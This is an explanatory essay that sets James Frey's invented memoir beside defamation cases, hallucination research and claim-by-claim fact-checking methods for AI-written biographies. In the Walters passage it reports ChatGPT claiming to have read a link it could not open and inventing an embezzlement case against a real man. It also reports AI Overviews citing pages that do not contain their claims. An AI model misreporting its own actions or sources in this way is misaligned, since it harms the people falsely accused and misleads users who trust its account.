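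The court files were empty because Frey had arranged for the court to expunge the records of his case around the time his book came out. He told the journalists that he wanted to "erect walls around myself." If Granville's police had lacked the space to keep old files, the search might have found no trace of a real arrest. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that an event never happened, unless one knows that the record would have survived.

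The sequel's account of Frey's three months in the Licking County jail had less basis in fact. Thorp read it and agreed that the jail housed inmates in units of 32, but he recognised very little else. Frey described five to seven deputies watching each unit, but Thorp said there was only one. He also said the jail had no barred doors, metal detectors, 15-foot fence or blue and yellow jumpsuits, all of which Frey had described.

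### Matching a man to an arrest

The searches in Michigan, where Frey went to high school, turned up one case, from June 1988. Frey writes that at his first drunk-driving arrest he set a county record with a blood alcohol level of .36 and spent a week in jail. According to the police report, two tests gave .21 and .20. He had chicken pox and was quickly released on bond to keep him away from other prisoners. Two weeks later he pleaded guilty to reckless driving, a lesser charge, and was fined $305.

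Three days after the article appeared, Frey complained on the talk show Larry King Live that the site had posted a police report with somebody else's name on it (CNN, *Interview With James Frey*, 2006). Bastone told Bialik that the document was a court record that gave the wrong middle name. The date of birth and address were right, and its numbers matched those on the mugshot and the police report.

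A name is a poor identifier by itself, since many people can share it and clerks make mistakes. A date of birth and an address narrow the possibilities a great deal. It is much more plausible that an officer wrote down the wrong middle name, or that Frey gave him the wrong one, than that a second James Frey had the same birthday and lived in the same house. The case numbers show that the court record, the police report and the photograph belong together, but they would also match if all three concerned another man. The birth date, the address and the face in the photograph connect these records to Frey.

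Frey had already accepted that the arrest was his. When the journalists asked why he had not expunged it too, he said that "it's not as big a deal as it is in the book."

Because of the same clerical error, a search limited to Frey's correct middle name might have missed the case and led the journalists to think he had invented this arrest too. When they asked officials to search for him elsewhere, they often supplied his date of birth or social security number.

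### The drug inquiry and "wanted in three states"

Frey also writes that the FBI investigated him for dealing drugs at university and questioned him five or six times. David Baer, who ran the Granville police inquiry in 1992, told The Smoking Gun that the FBI had nothing to do with it. A student informant had helped Baer's officers list 11 students suspected of dealing, and Frey was one of eight who had allegedly sold small amounts of cocaine. Frey's name appears nowhere else in a detailed 13-page report. The police interviewed seven students when they closed the inquiry that April, but not Frey.

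On CNN, Frey said that these documents listed him as the investigation's primary target. They do not, but they support him more than the rest of the article would suggest. An informant had named him to the police as a cocaine dealer, although the informant was trying to get himself out of trouble and so was not a very reliable witness.

Frey's claim that three states wanted him is vaguer. In the book he remembers being arrested in Michigan and North Carolina and skipping bail, and so supposes that both states want him. The Michigan court docket from 1988 mentions no outstanding warrant. Frey had placed the North Carolina arrest in Wilmington or neighbouring Wrightsville Beach, but the police in both towns, the county sheriff and the county's two courts had no record of him. An officer who searched the state's driving, criminal and court records also found nothing. Frey then told the journalists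 that neither case had involved drugs. He described the North Carolina case as a confrontation between people carrying open drinks in the street, and thought the Michigan case was probably a traffic citation.

Frey's claim that he was wanted in Ohio is harder to judge. Dudgeon's department had told him to appear in court ten days after his arrest. Frey said he was in the country for only a few days, went straight back to France, and dealt with the case after leaving the clinic. If so, he may have missed his hearing and may really have been wanted there, though for drunk driving and not for assaulting a policeman. The court file would show whether he was, but Frey had it expunged.

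### Two deaths at a railway crossing

Frey's most serious inventions concerned other people. In the book, his only friend after his family moves to Michigan is a girl called Michelle. In eighth grade, she tells her parents she is going to the cinema with Frey so she can secretly meet an older boy. The boy tries to beat a train across the tracks, and Michelle dies. The town blames Frey, and the police question him.

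Frey told the journalists that Michelle was Melissa Sanders, which let them look up the accident. It killed Sanders and her friend Jane Hall on 15 November 1986. Both were 17 and seniors in high school. Frey, also 17, was in the year below. The police questioned several students and produced a 16-page report that does not mention him. The chief investigator did not recognise his name and said a key witness would typically appear in such a report.

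That might not be enough by itself, since the police could have left out a conversation that led nowhere. But Frey had also written that Michelle's parents drove them to the cinema. Her father said that Hall had picked Melissa up that night, that he had never met Frey and that he "never drove him anywhere." Her mother thought she had met Frey once, and that he had dropped off a condolence card. She took Frey's version calmly, assuming that he had embroidered a few things as a writer.

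### How Frey's account shrank

Frey spoke to the journalists three times between 1 December and 6 January. The first two conversations were off the record, but Bastone told Keefer that the journalists had warned Frey they would try to verify whatever he said. When asked about the juvenile arrests, Frey said some were accurate and some were not. He conceded he had been in jail for much less than three months, then more or less agreed that he had been in custody only until someone paid his bail. The journalists still could only guess that he had been held for a day or two.

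Frey admitted on 14 December that he had embellished the Ohio arrest for "obvious dramatic reasons", but still insisted that he had hit a policeman and been carrying crack. The journalists had not yet seen Dudgeon's report, but they had a copy by 6 January. Frey did not know this when he offered them a witness, a college professor who, he said, had been in the car with him. There is no passenger in the book or in the police report, which records Frey saying that he was on his way to pick up a friend.

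Late that night Frey's lawyer, Martin Singer, sent a five-page letter threatening to sue if the site called Frey a liar. Singer referred to the passenger as a woman, although the journalists had assumed that Frey meant a male professor from the sequel. They published two days later without learning who the witness was. They could have asked for a name first, though a witness whom an author produces at the last minute would need a lot of checking too.

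Singer also suggested that the site had found the wrong police report, because Frey had been in trouble so often. The objection was reasonable in principle, since an event has to be matched to the right record, just as a person does. But Frey had told the journalists that the Granville police arrested him about a year before he entered the clinic, just after he pulled out of a parking lot and across a pavement. He had also said this was during a three- or four-day visit between stays in France. It is very unlikely that a different arrest would fit all these details.

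The journalists emailed Frey on the Saturday to ask for a last meeting, and he posted the email on his website. The email included much of what he had told them in confidence. According to The Smoking Gun, they decided that by posting it he had waived their agreement to keep his remarks confidential, so they quoted him in the article.

### What no public record could reach

The Smoking Gun never disputed that Frey had been in rehabilitation, at a Minnesota clinic he had identified as Hazelden. His publishers later put two fellow patients in touch with The New York Times. According to Truthdig's *Frey’s Rehab Chums Can’t Confirm Book Details*, which summarises the Times report, both men thought his overall description was accurate but could not confirm many of the specifics.

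Frey told CNN that only 18 of the book's 432 pages were in dispute, which he considered an acceptable share for a memoir. But that figure counts every page that nobody had been able to check as undisputed. Quill and Quire (2006) made a similar point, noting that most of the story takes place inside a clinic bound by confidentiality. A fairer calculation would compare the false claims with all the claims that had been checked. Frey does very badly on that measure, but the result can't simply be extended to the rest of the book, because the journalists had picked the part they could test and already suspected.

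The economist Steven Levitt tried to check another part of the book, in which Frey's girlfriend, Lilly, hangs herself on the day he leaves jail. Levitt searched a national database of death records and found no reasonably close match. Frey then told Winfrey that Lilly had really cut her wrists, so Levitt searched again and still found nothing. This makes Lilly's death more doubtful, but Frey says he disguised all the patients by changing details such as their ages, homes, and places and means of death. If that is true, Levitt could have seen the right record without recognising it.

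### Is a memoir allowed to be wrong about an arrest?

Frey's main defence was that a memoir is "a subjective retelling of events." He told CNN that much of the story took place 15 to 25 years earlier, often while he was under the influence of drugs or alcohol. Brian McHale, who studies literary hoaxes, told The Christian Science Monitor (*How true is that memoir?*) that "anybody in his right mind knows that a memoir is unreliable." The columnist Michael Wolff was surprised that anyone expected a book by an addict to be entirely true.

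Bad memory might explain some of the errors. A person could honestly remember .21 as .36 after 15 years, especially if friends had kept telling the story. But it is hard to misremember a few hours in a police station as three months in jail, and Frey did not really claim to have misremembered it. He had already said that he embellished the Ohio story for dramatic effect.

The argument about genre is stronger, but it is still not a sufficient defence of Frey. Carole Radziwill, also a memoirist, responded to it on the programme transcribed in CNN's *Oprah Winfrey Confronts 'Million Little Pieces' Author* (2006) by saying that the truth of a life is subjective but the facts underlying it are not. Nobody could use a police report to correct Frey about how frightened he was in Granville, but the officer he claimed to have hit was also there and could dispute that claim. Radziwill added that a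 writer's memories are his own, and that "you don't insert yourself into someone else's story." The train accident is an obvious example, since the Sanders family had their own knowledge of that night, which Frey's perspective could not change.

A general warning that memoirs are unreliable would not have helped readers much, because they would still not have known which parts to doubt. In May 2003, Frey assured Cleveland's Plain Dealer that he had changed only names and identifying details, and that his publisher had contacted the people in the book and found the events accurate. But Nan Talese, whose imprint published the book, later admitted to Winfrey that she had done nothing to check it.

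Frey also argued that the crimes did not matter, because the book was about addiction and nobody denied that he had been an addict. This is less convincing because he offered his recovery as an example to others. He rejected the twelve-step approach of Alcoholics Anonymous and advised people to "hold on" instead, and readers judged that advice partly by how bad his past seemed.

### The doubts of 2003

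People had questioned the book almost as soon as it came out. In 2003 Deborah Caulfield Rybak of the Minneapolis Star Tribune raised doubts about the opening flight and about a scene in which Frey has root-canal surgery without anaesthetic. Frey replied that he had never denied altering small details. The critic John Dolan recalls in Observatory's *How to Catch a Literary Fraud* that he also thought Lilly seemed invented.

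These doubts had little effect, probably in part because police and court files could not settle any of them. Frey could answer that he remembered the surgery, which was hard to disprove. He later said that his medical records seemed to support him but that the clinic thought his memory might be flawed, so the question is still unresolved. The Granville report was much harder for him to dispute.

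Fewer people cared about the book in 2003. Bastone told CNN that he was not following it then, and Wolff said the site investigated Frey only because Winfrey had made him so successful. After that success, a former counsellor at the clinic disputed the story to Winfrey's producers months before she turned against the book, according to Truthdig's *Frey Tale Was Debunked By Rehab Staffer Months Before Oprah Show*. Winfrey said that she asked the publishers when criticism began and they told her the book was true, but the publishers were relying on Frey.

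### The author's note and the refunds

Doubleday and Anchor, the hardback and paperback publishers, declared their support for Frey the day after the article appeared, as Los Angeles Times' *Website Finds Facts Behind Addiction Memoir Are Shaky* reported. Two days later a spokeswoman told CNN that the company saw no need to investigate. On 26 January, Winfrey confronted Frey on her programme, and he said he had "probably" both lied and made a mistake. The same day, the publishers acknowledged that he had altered facts and embellished incidents, apologised to readers, and stopped reprinting the book until they could add notes from themselves and Frey.

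In *a note to the reader*, Frey admitted that he had played no direct part in the train accident, had spent only several hours in custody, and had embellished the Ohio arrest. He wrote that he had wanted the stories to have the tension "that all great stories require", and that he had described a tougher person he had created in his mind to help him cope. He still called the book a subjective truth. Bastone told Bialik that he did not think the note was honest either.

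Readers filed at least sixteen lawsuits, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry on *A Million Little Pieces*. Random House, the publisher's parent company, had at first denied offering any special refund and told customers to go back to the shop. In September 2006, Random House and Frey reached a tentative settlement with the readers, which EBSCO's *A Million Little Pieces by James Frey* puts at $2.35 million. To claim a refund, readers had to send proof of purchase with either page 163 of the hardback or the front cover of the paperback, and swear that they had bought the book believing it was a memoir.

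### The Salt Path

In July 2025 The Observer used public records and interviews to challenge Raynor Winn's *The Salt Path*. Winn describes how she and her husband, Moth, lost their home in Wales through a bad investment in a friend's business. They set off to walk the coast of south-west England after doctors told Moth he had a fatal brain disease. Chloe Hadjimatheou, who led the investigation, reported that the couple's legal names were Sally and Tim Walker, so anyone checking records would have needed to search under those names rather than the ones in the book.

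The Observer gave a different explanation for the loss of the house. The widow of one of Winn's former employers alleged that Winn had taken about £64,000 from his firm, and the newspaper reported that the couple had borrowed against their home to repay the money. It also reported that they owned a property in France, and that specialists were sceptical about Moth's illness because he had lived with it for so long.

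Winn rejected this account. She said the dispute with her employer was not the one that cost them their home. She regretted mistakes she had made in the job, but said she had settled the matter without admitting liability and that the police had never charged her. She called the French property an uninhabitable ruin. Penguin postponed her next book.

Records can settle some of these questions much better than others. A land registry can show who owned a house, but no conviction establishes that Winn took the money, so that remains an allegation, which she disputes. She published letters from Moth's doctors in response to doubts about his illness. The letters are better evidence than her word, but she chose which ones to release, and outsiders cannot consult his medical file as journalists consulted the records in Granville's basement.

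## How a language model comes to say something false about a real person

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer described a father from Trondheim who had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of these crimes had happened, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the real difference in their ages is close to the one in the story. The Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) described the case in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority.

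James Frey also attached invented crimes to real places, and he could explain that he wanted a more dramatic story. ChatGPT had no comparable reason to accuse Holmen, so its error needs a different explanation. Some facts appear too rarely in the training text for a model to learn them. A model can also merge two people, accept a false assumption in a question, or misread a page found by a search. These causes produce errors in different places, so it helps a checker to know all of them.

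### Facts too rare to learn

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none gave the correct title or year.

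A birthday is a good test because nothing else about a person predicts it. A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur across millions of sentences, but it can learn a person's birthday only if its training text states it. Einstein's birthday appears there many times, while a less famous person's may appear once, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all.

Kalai and his colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, turn this into a mathematical argument. They consider a test in which a model sorts a pile of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods, by accepting as true those to which it assigns more than a certain probability. They prove that the share of the model's own statements that will be false is at least about twice the share of the pile it sorts wrongly, minus some corrections that are usually small. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore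 also write false ones.

They then estimate how often this happens, using an idea of Alan Turing's. In a large sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. Suppose a tenth of a model's training statements about birthdays concern people who appear only once. Then roughly a tenth of future questions, if they follow the same pattern, will concern people who are not in the training data. This holds even if the model has memorised every birthday it saw once, because those birthdays serve only to estimate how many others are missing.

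For arbitrary facts like these, the bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of those examples that are once-seen facts, and E is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's confidence departs from the frequencies in its training text. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. If s is 20%, δ is zero and there are a billion training examples, the model will get at least 19% of answers wrong. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls below 8% because the third term is much larger. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an earlier version of the argument that did not allow for questions or for the answer "I don't know."

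The result depends on several assumptions. One is that facts are random and unrelated, which is true of birthdays but much less so of most of a biography. A model given only a man's Norwegian name might guess that he lives in Trondheim, one of the country's largest cities, and be right. This could explain how ChatGPT got Holmen's home town, though noyb's complaint does not establish where the correct details came from. Another assumption is that people ask about the same subjects as the training text covers, in the same proportions. Someone who looks up a neighbour or a grandparent is probably asking about a person the text covers less, so the error rate could be higher. A third is that the training text contains no mistakes, and the mistakes in real text would make matters worse.

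The bound applies to a base model, which has learned to imitate text but has not yet been trained further to become a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is not inevitable after that further training, since a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

### Why models guess, and how often they now do

Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for declining to answer, so guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know." They propose deducting points for errors and telling the model the size of the penalty. If a wrong answer loses nine points, answering raises a model's expected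 score only when its confidence is above 90%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, which asks difficult factual questions from many fields, does penalise errors. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't change the score. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that at launch even the best models scored only slightly above zero. By late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

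The models behind these scores differ in how readily they guess. Fable 5.1 gave the highest share of correct answers, 68%. To score 46, it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered about 10%. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three. Gemini 4 Carbon was not among the top three for correct answers, so it got at most 66% right. It therefore got at most 12% wrong and declined or partly answered at least 22%. Carbon gave fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 but guessed less often, which is preferable when a model is writing biography.

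AA-Omniscience covers rare facts in general, and measurements for people specifically are older or much smaller. On PersonQA, OpenAI's own test of questions about people, its o3 model answered more questions correctly in April 2025 than the earlier o1 (59% against 47%) but hallucinated about twice as often (33% against 16%). OpenAI has since replaced both models. The researcher Martin Monperrus has asked many models for his own biography and counted the false facts. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, produced two, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced none in February 2026. A Qwen model answered that no widely recognised figure had his name. Monperrus accepts this as correct but notes that providing no biography is another kind of failure. He is well placed to check claims about himself, but he is only one subject, so the counts are little evidence of error rates in general.

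### Two people in one answer

Forrester (2026) points out in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* that a false answer can consist entirely of true facts. This can happen when the facts belong to different people. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, the American aerospace educator Jeffery Battle sued because Microsoft's Bing had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had gone to prison for conspiring to wage war against the United States. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes this as merging two unrelated documents about people with similar names.

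The Smoking Gun faced the same problem when a Michigan court record gave Frey the wrong middle name, and used his date of birth and address to confirm that the record was his. A model that receives two pages about men called Battle would also need to check whether they describe the same man, but it can generate text without first comparing their birth dates.

A model can also merge people who don't share a name. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, ChatGPT once described a long-serving court reporter as a criminal because it confused him with the cases he had covered. Something similar may have happened to James Keene, a former FBI operative who is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that a model writes above search results. Keene says that in May 2025 they described him as serving a life sentence without parole, and later as serving it for murdering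 three women. He is known for befriending in prison Larry Hall, a convicted kidnapper and suspected serial killer, to gather evidence. Hall is serving a life sentence, so the summaries may well have given Keene the sentence of the man he informed on. The court has not yet tested Keene's allegations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

Companies have had the same trouble. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, alleges that Google's AI named it as a defendant in the state attorney general's case against several other solar companies, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025). *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* describes a German case in which an AI Overview confused two publishers with other firms and said they were known for dubious business practices.

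A checker has to establish who was involved in these events, because asking only whether they happened would miss the error. The attorney general did sue some solar companies, and a man in Keene's story is serving a life sentence.

### Questions that assume too much

The conversation behind *Walters v. OpenAI* is unusually well documented because its logs became evidence. On 3 May 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, wanted a summary of a lawsuit the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the company's account of what followed.

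Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them correctly. He then started a new conversation and pasted only a link. ChatGPT answered that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT claimed to have reviewed the document and described a case about an unnamed treasurer who had embezzled money. Riehl asked whether it could read the link. It answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and friend of Riehl's. Riehl then asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT produced one.

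Riehl's later questions assumed first that the model could open the link, and then that the complaint had a paragraph about Walters. Both assumptions were false. The accurate summary earlier that day suggests that the model could summarise the complaint when it had the text. Its first reply to the link was also correct. It went wrong when Riehl asked again and it produced a legal summary, the sort of text that would normally follow such a request.

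Riehl searched for the case number ChatGPT gave and found that it belonged to an unrelated case. He then telephoned Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who told him the story was completely made up. OpenAI emphasises that the error was obvious to Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board and had the real complaint. A stranger to both men would have had less reason to doubt the story, which included a named defendant, a case number and a plausible crime.

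### Pages the model misreads

Web search lets a model read links but introduces other problems. Sergii Grybniak is suing Google and X over AI answers about his dispute with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The SEC had accused him of fraud and of selling crypto assets without registering them. A court found against him on registration but left the fraud allegations for trial, and he then settled without admitting anything. According to the complaint, the models wrote that a federal court had held him responsible for deception.

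The SEC's press release suggests how this could happen. It describes the alleged deceptions in detail, and the next paragraph begins with a court ruling in the SEC's favour. A hasty human reader could make the same mistake, and The Volokh Conspiracy notes that newspapers often face lawsuits over overstatements of this kind. The answer is nearly right, which makes it harder to catch than the story about Holmen. A check against outside sources would confirm the SEC, the court, the ruling and the man, and find an error only in what the court had decided.

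Sometimes the page a model cites doesn't contain the claim. Keene says that Google cited Wikipedia for the claim that he had received a life sentence, but the Wikipedia article did not mention one. Wolf River also says that the pages Google cited did not contain what Google said about it. A link therefore shows a checker where to look, but it isn't evidence for a claim until the checker has found the claim on the page.

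### The model as a memoirist

Knowing a memoirist's motive can help a checker. Frey wanted drama, so the most dramatic parts of his book deserved the most suspicion. A model has no reputation to improve, and it is trained to imitate text and score well on tests whatever the subject. Its mistakes should therefore be most common with rare facts, shared names and leading questions, and many will concern mundane details. The known complaints make these mistakes seem mostly dramatic because people sue over false claims of murder and fraud, but rarely over a wrong graduation year.

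Wilkomirski seems to have distorted memories of a real childhood, but a model working without search has no past experience to distort. Training may have changed the model's numerical values too little for it to reproduce a rare fact, such as a person's birthday. If the model invents a date instead, that date may have no origin for an investigator to find. A biography that merges details about different people is more like Wilkomirski's memoir, because a checker can trace its parts to real origins.

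A model can change its answer because its software picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, and in a new conversation it usually has no access to its earlier answer. Wilkomirski and Frey also changed their stories, but under pressure from journalists or records, and each could be confronted with what he had said before.

Questioning a model is therefore much less useful than questioning Frey. Frey's admission that he had embellished his arrest was good evidence, because he had been there and the admission went against his own interest. When Riehl asked ChatGPT why its answer had nothing to do with the document, it replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint by Gottlieb against Walters. A model may also apologise and withdraw a claim because that is the likely response to a complaint, even when the claim was true.

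The activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google will test how courts treat such statements. Starbuck is suing over false statements by Google's AI and offers some of the chatbot's own output as proof that the company acted with "actual malice", meaning that it knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this theory "sensational." Google failed to get the case dismissed in July 2026 (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Even so, a chatbot's output is not reliable evidence of what its maker's employees knew, because the chatbot has no access to their thoughts unless someone has written them down and supplied them.

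### Asking the same question again

A model's answers to the same question can vary, so a checker can find some errors by comparing them. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same man, at least two are wrong, and the checker can tell this without finding his birth certificate. Several methods automate the comparison.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, checks a passage written by a model by having the model respond to the same request again several times and testing whether the new passages support each sentence of the original. The researchers tried it on 238 short biographies by GPT-3, in which human annotators had found some inaccuracy in 73% of the sentences. They measured how well the method ranked inaccurate sentences above accurate ones, on a scale where perfect ranking scores 100 and random ranking scores 73. The best version scored 93.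 Ranking the accurate sentences first was harder, and that version scored 67, compared with 27 for random ranking.

Comparing answers word by word would cause false alarms, since "born in Biel" and "a native of Biel" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues dealt with this in a 2024 paper in Nature. Their method groups a model's answers by meaning and calculates the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

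entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of the answers in each group. If every answer means the same, the entropy is zero. Kalai's three different birthdays give ln 3, or about 1.1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. A simpler measure that ignored meaning managed 69%.

Neither method can detect an error that the model makes every time. A wrong answer repeated ten times has an entropy of zero, just as a right one does. In a milder case, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered two or three. The entropy of those answers can't exceed ln 2, about 0.7, so the entropy method would rate them as safer than the birthdays, although all of them were wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues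 found that inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, while consistent errors were just as common and sometimes more so. All the detection methods they tested struggled with consistent errors. If that pattern continues, asking again will catch a smaller share of mistakes as models improve.

The Walters and Keene cases show both possibilities. The day after the original conversation, Riehl and Walters each retyped Riehl's questions into ChatGPT word for word, and neither got the embezzlement story. Repeated sampling would probably have caught the error, but only in a new conversation. In the old one, ChatGPT kept repeating the accusation, and those repetitions were not separate attempts because its earlier answers were part of the text it was continuing.

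Keene, by contrast, says that Google's summaries wrongly described him as sentenced to life in prison, first in May 2025 and again in June 2026. Errors that come from search may often be stable, because the same query tends to find the same pages, which are likely to cause the same confusion. Comparing repeated answers can't expose such an error, so a checker has to compare the claim with outside evidence.

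### Private answers and their correction

Everyone who bought *A Million Little Pieces* got the same text, so people who had known Frey or the clinic could dispute his claims. Most chatbot answers reach only one person, who may know nothing about the subject, and someone else who asks may get a different answer. Holmen found the story about himself because he happened to ask, and Riehl happened to know Walters. AI Overviews are more public, but PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that Wolf River learned of the problem only when its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024 and former customers explained what they had read.

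A false statement is also harder to correct in a model than in a book. A publisher can withdraw the book or add a note to later copies. The closest equivalent would be to change the model itself, and it is not obvious how to change what it generates about one man. In an earlier dispute over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts.

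According to Euronews (2025), OpenAI replied that the version of ChatGPT in Holmen's case had since gained web search. ChatGPT no longer tells the murder story when asked about him, which noyb attributes to web search. But noyb wants OpenAI to delete the false output and retrain the model, because search may only hide what the model would otherwise generate. It has also asked for a fine. Ireland's data protection commission had taken over as the lead regulator by June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026.

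On 19 May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in Walters's lawsuit, partly because Riehl had not believed the output and had seen repeated warnings about errors. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the judge also found no negligence or actual malice, and that Walters conceded he had suffered no harm. He had never asked for a correction, and OpenAI first heard of the error when he sued. Nobody could reproduce the error, so there was little left to correct.

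A Munich court gave disclaimers much less weight in the case of the two publishers. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that the judges replied that an AI Overview was a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign it might be unreliable. They ordered Google to stop spreading the claims, and Google said it would appeal. The rulings differ partly because Riehl had the real document open, which an ordinary person searching for a publisher does not.

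Wolf River has the strongest evidence of harm. It alleges that one customer abandoned a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after the chief executive explained that the claims were false, and it puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. Google said it had fixed the error quickly, but PPC Land reports that the false claim still appeared on 11 November 2025. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

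## Splitting an account into claims and checking each one

Holmen, Walters and Wolf River Electric each learned of one false story about themselves. Estimating how much of what a model writes about people is false requires checking a great many whole biographies. Since 2023 researchers have mostly used programs for this. Much like a magazine fact-checker, the programs split a text into claims, look up each one and count how many are supported.

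### An invented life in ten claims

Suppose a model writes the following about Edith Tarrow, an invented botanist:

> Edith Tarrow was a botanist, born in Hull in 1908. She studied at the University of Leeds, where she met her husband, the chemist Paul Reiss, and she bred potatoes there during the war. She spoke fluent Russian and won a medal from the Royal Horticultural Society. She was an inspiration to everyone who knew her.

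The program begins by extracting the claims. It should skip the last sentence, since no record could show whether everyone who knew Tarrow found her inspiring. It then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "She bred potatoes there during the war" is useless as a search query until the program names the woman, the place and the war.

Next it searches for evidence, in Wikipedia or on the web, and passes what it finds to a **verifier**. This is a program, usually a language model with a search tool, that gives each claim one of three results. The claim is **supported** if there is evidence for it, **contradicted** if there is evidence against it, and **not found** if there is no evidence either way. For Tarrow the results might be these:

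| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Edith Tarrow was a botanist | Supported |
| Edith Tarrow was born in Hull | Supported |
| Edith Tarrow was born in 1908 | Contradicted (a register gives 1906) |
| Edith Tarrow studied at the University of Leeds | Supported |
| Edith Tarrow married Paul Reiss | Supported |
| Paul Reiss was a chemist | Supported |
| Tarrow and Reiss met at the University of Leeds | Not found |
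| Tarrow bred potatoes at Leeds during the Second World War | Supported |
| Edith Tarrow spoke fluent Russian | Not found |
| Edith Tarrow won a Royal Horticultural Society medal | Not found |

The last step is to turn the results into a score. Recent systems still follow this outline. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) splits a text into claims, makes each one self-contained, retrieves passages and estimates the probability that each claim is true. Every claim starts at one half. Supporting passages raise the probability and contradicting passages lower it, so if a claim is still at exactly one half, the search found nothing useful about it.

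### From Wikipedia to web search

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made the procedure standard with *FActScore*. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, asked three systems for a biography of each, and had human annotators compare every claim with Wikipedia. They checked individual claims because whole sentences were too coarse. A sentence by ChatGPT contained 4.4 claims on average, and two sentences in five mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. A checker who had to pass or fail a whole sentence would either reject many true claims or accept false ones.

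Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from Perplexity, which could search the web. These figures describe systems from early 2023 and are now out of date. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, which agrees with the argument about rare facts. Claims late in a biography were also less accurate than early ones, perhaps because a model starts with the facts its training text repeats most, such as nationality and profession.

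Min and colleagues then automated the check by retrieving Wikipedia passages and asking a language model whether each claim was true. The best versions came within two percentage points of the human scores, but an accurate average can hide wrong judgments about individual claims. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones, so its scores were too high. The smaller model, combined with a second statistical test, made more mistakes, but they went in both directions and cancelled out, which made its average more accurate.

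FActScore makes three assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, all claims matter equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps all three. The assumption that all claims matter equally causes the most trouble. Wikipedia biographies meet the other two fairly well, but archives do so less reliably, as the conflicting dates for Bruno Grosjean's arrival in Adelboden showed.

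Wei and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Google Search in a 2024 system called SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. According to *HalluLens* (2025), this let them check subjects beyond biography against current information. SAFE also added two steps after extracting claims, one to resolve vague references and one to drop claims not worth checking.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found several faults in how SAFE splits texts into claims. It still extracted everything a text contained, including "3.2 is a number" and one writer's claim that his grandfather had assembled a television. It turned one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. The step meant to remove unimportant claims also removed some good ones.

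VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of a single event or state with any details of time and place needed to identify it. The extraction model is given each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace words like "she" and "there" with the names they refer to as it extracts each claim. VeriScore then uses each claim as a search query and gives the verifier up to ten results.

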